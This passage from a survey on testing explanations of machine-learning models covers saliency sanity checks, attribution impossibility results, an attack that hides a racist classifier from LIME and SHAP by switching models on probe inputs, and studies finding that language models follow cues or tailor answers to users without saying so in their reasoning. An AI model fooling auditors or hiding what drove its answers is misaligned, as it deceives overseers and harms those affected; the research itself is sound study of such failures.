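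An attribution method fails if the maps being compared are highly similar. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and in a separate test randomised each layer on its own. In a third test, they shuffled the labels of the training data, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

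Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the bird might now count against it. People who only looked at the maps could easily miss this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

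Later work questioned whether failing the test shows a fault in the attribution method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, any network may respond mainly to that object, whatever its weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

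*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two further objections. First, random noise does extremely well on the test, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they passed. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a true map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. In networks whose connections skip over layers, even the output scores stayed similar after the researchers randomised some of the weights.

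Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient on a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred ones, the reverse of the randomisation result. They conclude that researchers should not rank methods by how much their maps change. This seems right, but the second objection applies less well to the most striking failures, in which randomising the whole network left the maps intact. If an attribution doesn't change at all when the model changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in that model.

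### Models whose reasons are known

Another approach is to build a model, or the data it learns from, so that the right answer is known in advance. Jacovi and colleagues did this with their artificial marker words. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and used it to check the feature-removal tests themselves. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With ROAR, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

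*XAI-Units* (2025) applies the same idea systematically, through a collection of small tests like those programmers use to check software. It notes that without known answers, most measures show only how a method compares with other methods, not how good it is.

This approach assumes a method that works on the built model will also work on the real one. A method that explains the loan model correctly may still fail on a neural network, because the loan model's scores are linear. A researcher who plants a clue in the training data must also check that the model uses it.

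Testing attribution methods on known formulas is most useful for exposing failures. Cai and colleagues give the example (x₁ − x₂)², evaluated at (1, 1) and compared with (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives both features an attribution of 0 because their effects cancel out along the path. But changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1, so an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that a feature has no effect.

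### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is not confined to unusual formulas. They asked whether an attribution can tell a user how the model behaves near a particular case, for example whether a little more income would raise the output. Their theorem covers attributions with two properties:

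- The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the background cases.
- If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also requires that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, that some background cases lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way nearby and another way further off. Neural networks generally meet the last condition, but linear models don't.

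Under these conditions, no way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the theorem's terms,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't, each measured on the least favourable model. Tossing a coin to decide gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit.

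The proof holds the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. For example, two banks might use models whose reject scores depend only on income. Both models give a score of 0 at the average income and 4 at 20,000 euros below it, so an applicant with the lower income gets an attribution of +4 from both. Earning slightly more would lower this applicant's reject score in the first model but raise it in the second, where the score falls only at higher incomes. The attribution is a correct comparison with the average applicant, but the applicant can't tell from it which bank they are dealing with.

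A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. To measure how a feature affected a model's output, they made 20 copies of a case, moved that feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range in each, and ran the model on every copy. They then checked whether attributions predicted both the direction of the change in output and whether the feature mattered much.

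SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small by current standards, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, which few users would care about. Even so, given these results, it is risky to use a SHAP value to decide what to change.

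Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it. They calculate that if a watermark covering 10 pixels of an X-ray affects the output, about 20,000 runs would detect the effect more than 90% of the time, without any false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. A bank would need far fewer runs to find out whether more income would help an applicant.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and district carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that uses income and the next a model that uses district. A ranking that is true of each model has to change between them, even if both make the same decisions.

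### Hiding a model's bias from LIME and SHAP

A company may also want its explanations to be false. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods run the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real cases. Their attack combines two models with a detector:

- If the input looks real, use the biased model.
- If it looks like one of the altered inputs, use a harmless model.

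Slack and colleagues built classifiers that make extremely racist decisions about real people but use a harmless model on most of the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Both methods produced innocent-looking explanations for these classifiers on several real datasets, including the COMPAS data on re-arrest.

*SHLIME* (2025) describes the danger for regulators who can run a model but not look inside it, and proposes a defence. More explanation tests would not necessarily help. A deletion test also uses altered inputs, so the system may switch to the harmless model during the test, and the result would then confirm the false explanation. An auditor would do better to compare decisions on real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar, because the company can't switch models for those applicants without changing its actual decisions.

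### What passing a test shows

Even if a company is honest, passing one test may not make an explanation suitable for the way someone uses it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows this with the Wells Fargo method for choosing the reasons in a rejection letter. Suppose a model scores an applicant's risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Overdue payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5.

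The method uses Shapley values, so it divides the 4 points equally between the two features that act together. Each gets 2, and a letter with room for two reasons names the overdue payments and the recent applications. This letter comes first on a test of whether it names the features with the largest shares of the score. It does not come first on comprehensiveness, because removing the two named features would lower the score by 5.5 points, while removing the overdue payments and the heavy credit use would lower it by 7. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than anything else, but the letter would give them no reason to check it.

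Testing features one at a time can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are, correcting one alone changes nothing, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither feature matters. Passing a test therefore shows only that the attribution is right about the changes the test made and the output it measured. Passing the randomisation test shows less, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

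Most published results are also averages over many cases, and a method with a good average can be wrong about any one of them. For a single applicant, the most useful evidence usually comes from the simplest test, in which the bank corrects the disputed entry, runs the model again and sees whether the decision changes.

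## Testing the explanations language models give of themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of attributions. But it has learned from many examples of people giving reasons, so it can write a sensible reason for an answer regardless of what produced the answer.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it every time and cited its popularity in its written reasoning. When they moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Readers could not have discovered this effect of position from the explanation alone, because the show really is popular.

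### Whether models mention what changed their answers

Researchers usually catch such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt. In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. They found that models could follow a cue without mentioning it in their step-by-step reasoning.

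Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on two newer models. Some prompts were multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". Others asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and included the user's own opinion. The researchers picked out cases where removing the cue made the model's answer at least 50 percentage points less common, then asked the model why it had given that answer. The table shows how often it named the cue:

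| Model | User's opinion | Multiple-choice cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 38% |

Both models answered without reasoning at length first. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, tested 15 models that do write out their reasoning. The models saw evidence of what the user thought, then answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, which is how AI agents often receive information.

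Gema and colleagues looked at answers that took the user's side and measured how often the models' reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the user's preference from raw material, and less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

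The absolute rates are harder to interpret because some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, in which case there was no tailoring to report. Each question had two sides, and answers took the user's side in only 43% to 58% of the cases analysed.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It gave eleven models hints that they had to decode, for example by working out an arithmetic expression. The models tended to write out how they used the hint, even when they could have decoded it silently. Written reasoning may therefore record calculations better than it records the influence of background information.

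Even when the reasoning mentions a cue, the sentence that mentions it may have had no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered to the outcome. When the prompt contained a cue, usually no step mattered much, including the steps that mentioned the cue. The cue often seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began. If so, the sentence about the cue may still be true, but the rest of the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

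### Simulation precision and simulation generality

Planted cues reveal only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. A broader test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer is correct.

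A language model's explanation of one answer can conflict with its answer to a related question. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues measure simulatability with two numbers. Both use only the follow-up inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction:

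- Simulation precision = the share of the observer's predictions that match the model's outputs.
- Simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these inputs.

For example, suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the loan model. It explains one rejection by writing, "I reject applicants who have missed more payments than average." An observer uses this to predict four more decisions:

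| Applicant | Prediction | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: i = −3, m = 1 | Reject | Reject |
| B: i = −3, m = 2 | Reject | Reject |
| C: i = 0, m = 1 | Reject | Approve |
| D: i = −2, m = 0 | None | Refer |

Applicant D doesn't count, because the explanation doesn't cover people with an average number of missed payments. Two of the other three predictions are correct, so simulation precision is 2/3.

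One of the similarity measures Chen and colleagues use divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair. We can do the same with the applicants' feature values. A and B have the same income but different numbers of missed payments, so they share one of three distinct values and their similarity is 1/3. A and C share only their number of missed payments, so their similarity is also 1/3. B and C share nothing, so theirs is 0. The average similarity is 2/9, and simulation generality is one minus that, which is 7/9, or about 0.78.

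A more careful explanation would be "I reject applicants who earn at least 20,000 euros less than average and have missed exactly one more payment than average." This is always correct, so its simulation precision is 1. But all the applicants it covers have missed the same number of payments, so its simulation generality is only 0.67 even if their incomes all differ.

Simulation generality differs from coverage. A rule that covers half of all applicants has high coverage, but its simulation generality is low if those applicants are nearly identical. Simulation precision also differs from rule precision, because it depends on both what the explanation states and what an observer infers from it.

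### What Chen and colleagues found

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and on judging which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Language models wrote the follow-up questions. Human observers made the predictions for the first task, using common sense where the explanation left a gap. GPT-4 made the predictions for the second task, where people had often disagreed.

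Average simulation precision was between 77% and 84% on the yes/no questions and between 85% and 93% on the replies. GPT-4's explanations were about six points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Precision was similar whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. As a check, the researchers made the models justify answers they had not chosen. Precision on the yes/no questions fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can at least detect explanations of an answer the model did not choose.

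The most important finding is that people's plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with simulation precision (about 0.02). Different people's ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with one another, so the ratings were not just noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. Simulation generality did not correlate with precision either, so researchers need to measure both.

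One weakness of the precision figures is that Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers could predict the answers without an explanation. Observers could get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right by guessing.

An observer can also predict a model's answer wrongly even when the explanation is true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that compares weights to reach the answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which a true explanation of the first answer might not include.

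### Explanations of open-ended answers

Many useful outputs, such as summaries, have no single correct wording for an observer to predict. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore test separate pieces of the explanation:

1. Split the explanation into small points, such as "include the key event".
2. Write new inputs to which all the points apply.
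3. Run the model on each new input and count the share of the points that its output follows.

They tried this on news summaries and medical advice. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo when people judged the outputs:

| Task | When the model explained | Simulation precision | Simulation generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.89 | 0.49 |
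| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain answers that depend on detailed knowledge. Small changes to a medical question can also change the right advice completely. If someone with chest pain during exercise mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model may recommend giving up the supplement instead of warming up for longer.

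The two tasks were not equally fair tests. The researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and its explanations of medical advice specific, so some of the difference in generality came from the instructions. An abstract point is also easy to satisfy, since almost any summary includes the key event. The step that split explanations into points worked for 96% of the summary explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. Poor splitting may have lowered the medical scores, although outputs that deliberately followed the explanation got a perfect score.

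### How much an explanation adds to a prediction

Mayne and colleagues supplied the missing baseline by having observers predict each answer with and without the explanation. They report the normalised simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

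The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The follow-up cases were mostly real records that differed from the original in one or two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalised.

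For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Explanations might also help just because any sensible reason for an answer is informative. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The small remainder is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

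Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain |
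|---|---|
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| An attribution rewritten fluently by another language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own reason, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

More fluent wording did not make attributions more useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5-mini much more, mostly by providing information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped it predict the other models' answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, the reasoning had already noted that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", the subject of the follow-up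 question.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. People in the same study gained only 2 points but became much more confident. Their 2-point gain is a normalised gain of about 5% on Mayne and colleagues' scale.

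The language models' gains from explanations may be inflated. The models could decline to make a prediction, and on one set of yes/no questions the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing. Explanations may have helped partly by making it decline less often. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for testing people.

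The choice of follow-up questions also affects the results. Some were made by changing a word, a quantity or an assumption in the original question, and language models wrote the others. The weaker observer often gained most on questions with a changed key word, while questions with a changed quantity were among those where the stronger observer gained most. People gained 6 points on questions with added background facts, but lost 2 on those written by GPT-3.5. Each of these human results rests on 100 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

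Judging by participants' comments, an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question. It could mislead them when it contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Karvonen and colleagues used harder cases. They searched for surprising behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short program's output in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong responses to 1 in 30. They then asked observers to predict whether edits like this one would change a model's behaviour.

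Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not improve these predictions. The researchers then trained the models on the causes their experiments had found. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Strong observers could already predict well from the original conversation, and the specific causes given in these explanations were often wrong.

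The planted-cue test shows that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to name cues whether or not they had affected its answer. After training, its explanations cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of cases where it had not. The larger model improved more, citing the opinion in 61% of cases where it had changed the answer and 31% where it had not.

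Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from ordinary explanations, while Mayne and colleagues did find one. Karvonen and colleagues think the type of task may explain the difference. A patient's record has a short list of features, so an explanation that names the important ones will often mention the one that changes. A long conversation can influence a model in many more ways, and the explanation may not mention the relevant one.

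The two studies also differ on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first one's behaviour. The second model's predictions were just as accurate. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they compared explanations from models without this training, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Even so, the fact that a model is explaining itself is only a weak reason to trust the explanation more.

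### Testing a stated reason for rejecting an option

We can sometimes test an explanation directly instead of asking an observer to predict the model's behaviour. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) did this with contrastive explanations. If a model says it rejected a candidate because the candidate's profile lacks a certain fact, a researcher can add the fact and ask again.

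The questions came with short profiles of four or six candidates, such as films. After choosing an answer, the model had to name a candidate it had ruled out and state what was missing from that candidate's profile. In a pilot, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact in about 32% of specific complaints, so checking the profile was enough to show that these explanations were false, without an experiment.

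In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its explanation was that it had ruled out the other film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

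The added sentence didn't have to be true, because the model had complained only that the information was missing. Rastogi took such sentences from other candidates' profiles and changed the subject. To find out whether the missing fact caused a switch, the experiment compared five versions of each question:

- the named fact added to the rejected candidate
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length added to the rejected candidate
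- the named fact added to a third candidate that the model had not mentioned
- the irrelevant sentence added to the third candidate
- no change

The irrelevant sentences show whether any addition would have had the same effect, and the third candidate shows whether the location matters. The unchanged version shows whether the model repeats its answer. The models did so all 1,264 times, because Rastogi had set them to always choose the most probable next token.

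The table gives pairs of counts for three groups. The first count in each pair is the number of questions where only the first edit made the model choose the edited candidate, and the second is the number where only the second edit did. The odds ratio, in brackets, is here the first count divided by the second. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for 12 tests.

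| Group | Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the third candidate | Irrelevant sentence at the rejected candidate against the third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | 25 and 7 (3.57)* | 17 and 6 (2.83) | 19 and 9 (2.11) |
| Three other models, four candidates | 10 and 6 (1.67) | 13 and 4 (3.25) | 11 and 9 (1.22) |
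| The first three models, six candidates | 32 and 15 (2.13) | 22 and 5 (4.40)* | 36 and 9 (4.00)* |

The odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26) is the best evidence that the named fact mattered, and it remains significant whichever of the three models we leave out. But the absolute effect is small, since the two sentences produced different results on only 32 of about 380 questions, and the named fact increased the rate of switching by about 5 percentage points.

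This result was not significant with three other models (corrected p = 1.00) or with six candidates (p = 0.15). Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to find an effect at the third candidate. That effect was not significant in the first group either (p = 0.24), and it was significant with six candidates only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

These failures don't show that the effect is absent. All six comparisons between the named fact and the irrelevant sentence point in the same direction, and the second group in particular produced too few switches for a sensitive test. Rastogi also found that, in all six comparisons, the named fact raised the probability the models gave to the edited candidate more than the irrelevant sentence did.

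The strongest result concerned where an irrelevant sentence was placed, not the missing fact. Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence to either the rejected candidate or the third one. With six candidates, the model switched to the edited candidate four times as often when it was the rejected one (p = 0.0008). One likely reason is that the rejected candidate was usually the model's second choice. Before any edit, the first three models gave it about twice the probability of the third candidate, so a small disturbance may have been enough to put it first. Rastogi tried to check this by comparing candidates that started with similar probabilities, but too few questions qualified to settle it. The probability measure also showed the opposite effect for this comparison, so how placement affects these models remains unclear.

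The named facts also differed from the irrelevant sentences in fluency. In the third of questions where the two were most similar in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A new date can also change which answer is right, so a switch may be a sensible response to new evidence. That can't fully explain the effect, because in the first group it was larger on questions where an added date couldn't change the right answer.

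An early version of the software used to extract the models' answers often recorded a model's choice as the candidate it had just rejected. This error could have changed the conclusions, because without the correction six of the 12 tests would have been significant instead of four.

A model's stated reason may be true even if the model doesn't switch. For example, the rejected loan applicant's missed payment was a real obstacle to approval, although removing it alone leads only to a referral. A switch doesn't prove the reason true either, because asking again produces a second decision. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. An irrelevant sentence about Chilean football could also have produced some of the switches, so a researcher who added only the missing facts and counted the switches would have given the models' explanations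 too much credit.

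## Comparing explanation methods by the three properties

A bank that wants to explain its loan decisions has to choose between methods, but most of the tests described so far measure one property of one kind of explanation. Before the bank can compare methods by a property such as generality, it must decide what the property means (say, how many applicants an explanation applies to), how to measure it (coverage), which applicants to measure it on, and what counts as a good result. Coverage of 12% was the best possible for a reliable rule about rejections, but it would be poor for a rule about approvals.

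The bank also has to convert different kinds of explanation to a common form, because counterfactual explanations don't list attributions and attribution lists have no coverage.

### Twelve properties and how researchers test them

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew up a list of twelve properties from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good:

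| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it separates this output from other outputs or events |
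| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard its features, and their interactions, are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | How long it is |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probabilities |
| User | Context | Whether it suits the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Whether it agrees with what people already believe |
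| User | Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

In this list, correctness means truthfulness and coherence means plausibility. Generality has no entry of its own. Continuity includes part of it, and completeness includes coverage, which is one measure of how much of the model's output a set of explanations accounts for. A comparison based on the list could therefore favor a method for giving stable explanations even if each one applied to only one case.

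Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 to find out which properties researchers test. They found 606 papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and 361 of these introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. Of the 312 that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with selected examples, 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and 22% included a user study. Experts in the relevant field took part in fewer than a quarter of the user studies, so about 5% of the 312 papers included them.

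Selected examples are weak evidence even when researchers choose them honestly. If a heatmap (an attribution drawn over an image) highlights something odd, the fault may lie in the explanation or in the model, and researchers can't tell which by looking at the picture. For example, a heatmap that highlighted the snow for the wolf classifier that relied on it would look wrong, even though it correctly showed what the model used.

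Most papers that reported measurements covered only one or two of the twelve properties. The largest group, 73 papers, covered exactly one, often coherence. Many researchers had therefore measured only how sensible their explanations looked, which is a poor guide to whether they are true.

Practice was improving, since the share of papers that relied only on examples fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The review does not include the main human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, and ends before most research on language models' explanations of themselves.

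### What a contrastivity score measures

In this literature, a high score for contrastivity usually means that a method gives different explanations for different outputs. In the most direct test, which Nauta and colleagues call target sensitivity, the researcher asks for explanations of two different outputs and checks that they differ. In their review, only papers about heatmaps had used this test.

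A method can pass this test without answering "why X rather than Y?" For the rejected loan applicant (i = −2, m = 1), the attributions to the three scores, relative to the average applicant, are:

| Score explained | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −4 | −1 |
| Refer | 0 | −2 |
| Reject | 0 | +1 |

All three rows differ, so the method passes. But to answer a contrastive question, someone again has to choose a foil and subtract its row from the row for "reject".

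A method could also pass the test without examining the model, by always highlighting income for approve, missed payments for reject and both for refer. And a true explanation can fail the test. Suppose the bank adds a fourth output, "reject and notify the branch", with the score m − 1. Missed payments affect this score exactly as they affect the reject score, so a truthful method has to give the same attributions for both. It would then fail the test, although the identical attributions correctly indicate that nothing in the application made the difference between the two outputs.

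Another test in the review trains a separate classifier to guess the model's output from the explanation alone. A written explanation that only named the decision would pass. Herrera combines the two ideas by defining contrastivity as a method's ability to differentiate between classes and so give insight into why the model chose one over another. The examples above show that a method can differentiate between classes without giving that insight.

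Honegger's master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), applied a similar idea to cases instead of outputs. It compared LIME and SHAP on three requirements: identical cases should get identical explanations, different cases should get different ones, and similar cases should get similar ones. On 5,355 house-price predictions, SHAP always met the first requirement and LIME never did, because LIME draws random variants each time it runs. Similarity between houses also matched similarity between explanations more closely for SHAP (average rank correlation 0.70, against 0.49 for LIME). Honegger concluded that SHAP's explanations should generally be more accurate and easier to understand than LIME's.

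The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the three requirements involves the model. A method that repeated each house's features as the explanation would score perfectly on all three. The second requirement would also penalise generality if applied to rules, because a general rule gives many different cases the same explanation.

### A benchmark with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) scored 24 combinations of explanation method and neural network on several properties. They generated pictures of 50 imaginary bird species, each with a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. A computer draws the birds, so it can redraw the same picture without the beak. They also removed parts at random from half the training images, so the networks would be used to incomplete birds. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs that make pixel-deletion tests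 hard to trust.

To compare different kinds of explanation, they converted each one into a list of important parts and, where possible, a number for the importance of each part. They then ran three groups of tests:

- **Completeness:** The listed parts should be enough to identify the species. Keeping only those parts should preserve the network's output, and removing them should change it. The list should leave out parts and background objects that make no difference.
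- **Correctness:** The parts with the highest numbers should be the ones whose removal lowers the score most.
- **Contrastivity:** The researchers choose two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and ask for an explanation of each species' score. Each explanation should give more weight to the pair that its own species shares with the bird.

All scores run from 0 to 1, but they don't have the same zero point. The correctness score is one half plus half the average rank correlation, so random numbers would get about 0.5. Random numbers would also get about 0.5 for contrastivity. The table shows the results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches:

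| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer LRP (designed for transformers) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RISE (hides random areas of the image) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Rollout (combines attention across layers) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
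| LIME | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The methods are weakest on correctness. The best score for any combination, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58, and gradient × input does little better than chance here. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods are fairly good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking them. They add that a single number for each part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

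The two zeros for contrastivity have different causes. Rollout gives the same map whatever species you ask about, so it can't distinguish between them. LIME was never tested for correctness or contrastivity, because the benchmark used it only to mark areas as important or unimportant, which left no numbers to compare. Its mean of 0.30 is just its completeness score divided by three, and on completeness it beats Integrated Gradients.

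The contrastivity test requires explanations to differ in the right way, which is stricter than only requiring them to differ. But neither of the two species in the test is the one in the picture, so the test covers what counts in favour of species A and what counts in favour of species B, but not why the network chose species C rather than A.

One method in the study does address that question, by swapping regions between pictures of two species to find the exchanges that most change the network's answer. Hesse and colleagues tested it separately, by checking whether each swap exchanged matching parts. For birds that differed in about four parts, nearly three swaps on average did not match, and one swap exchanged the area around an eye for part of a neck. These mismatches make the explanations hard to understand but not false, since the swaps may well have had the stated effect on the network.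 None of the tests measured generality.

### Whether rankings agree

The ranking also depended on the network being explained. The table gives the mean scores of four methods on three networks:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
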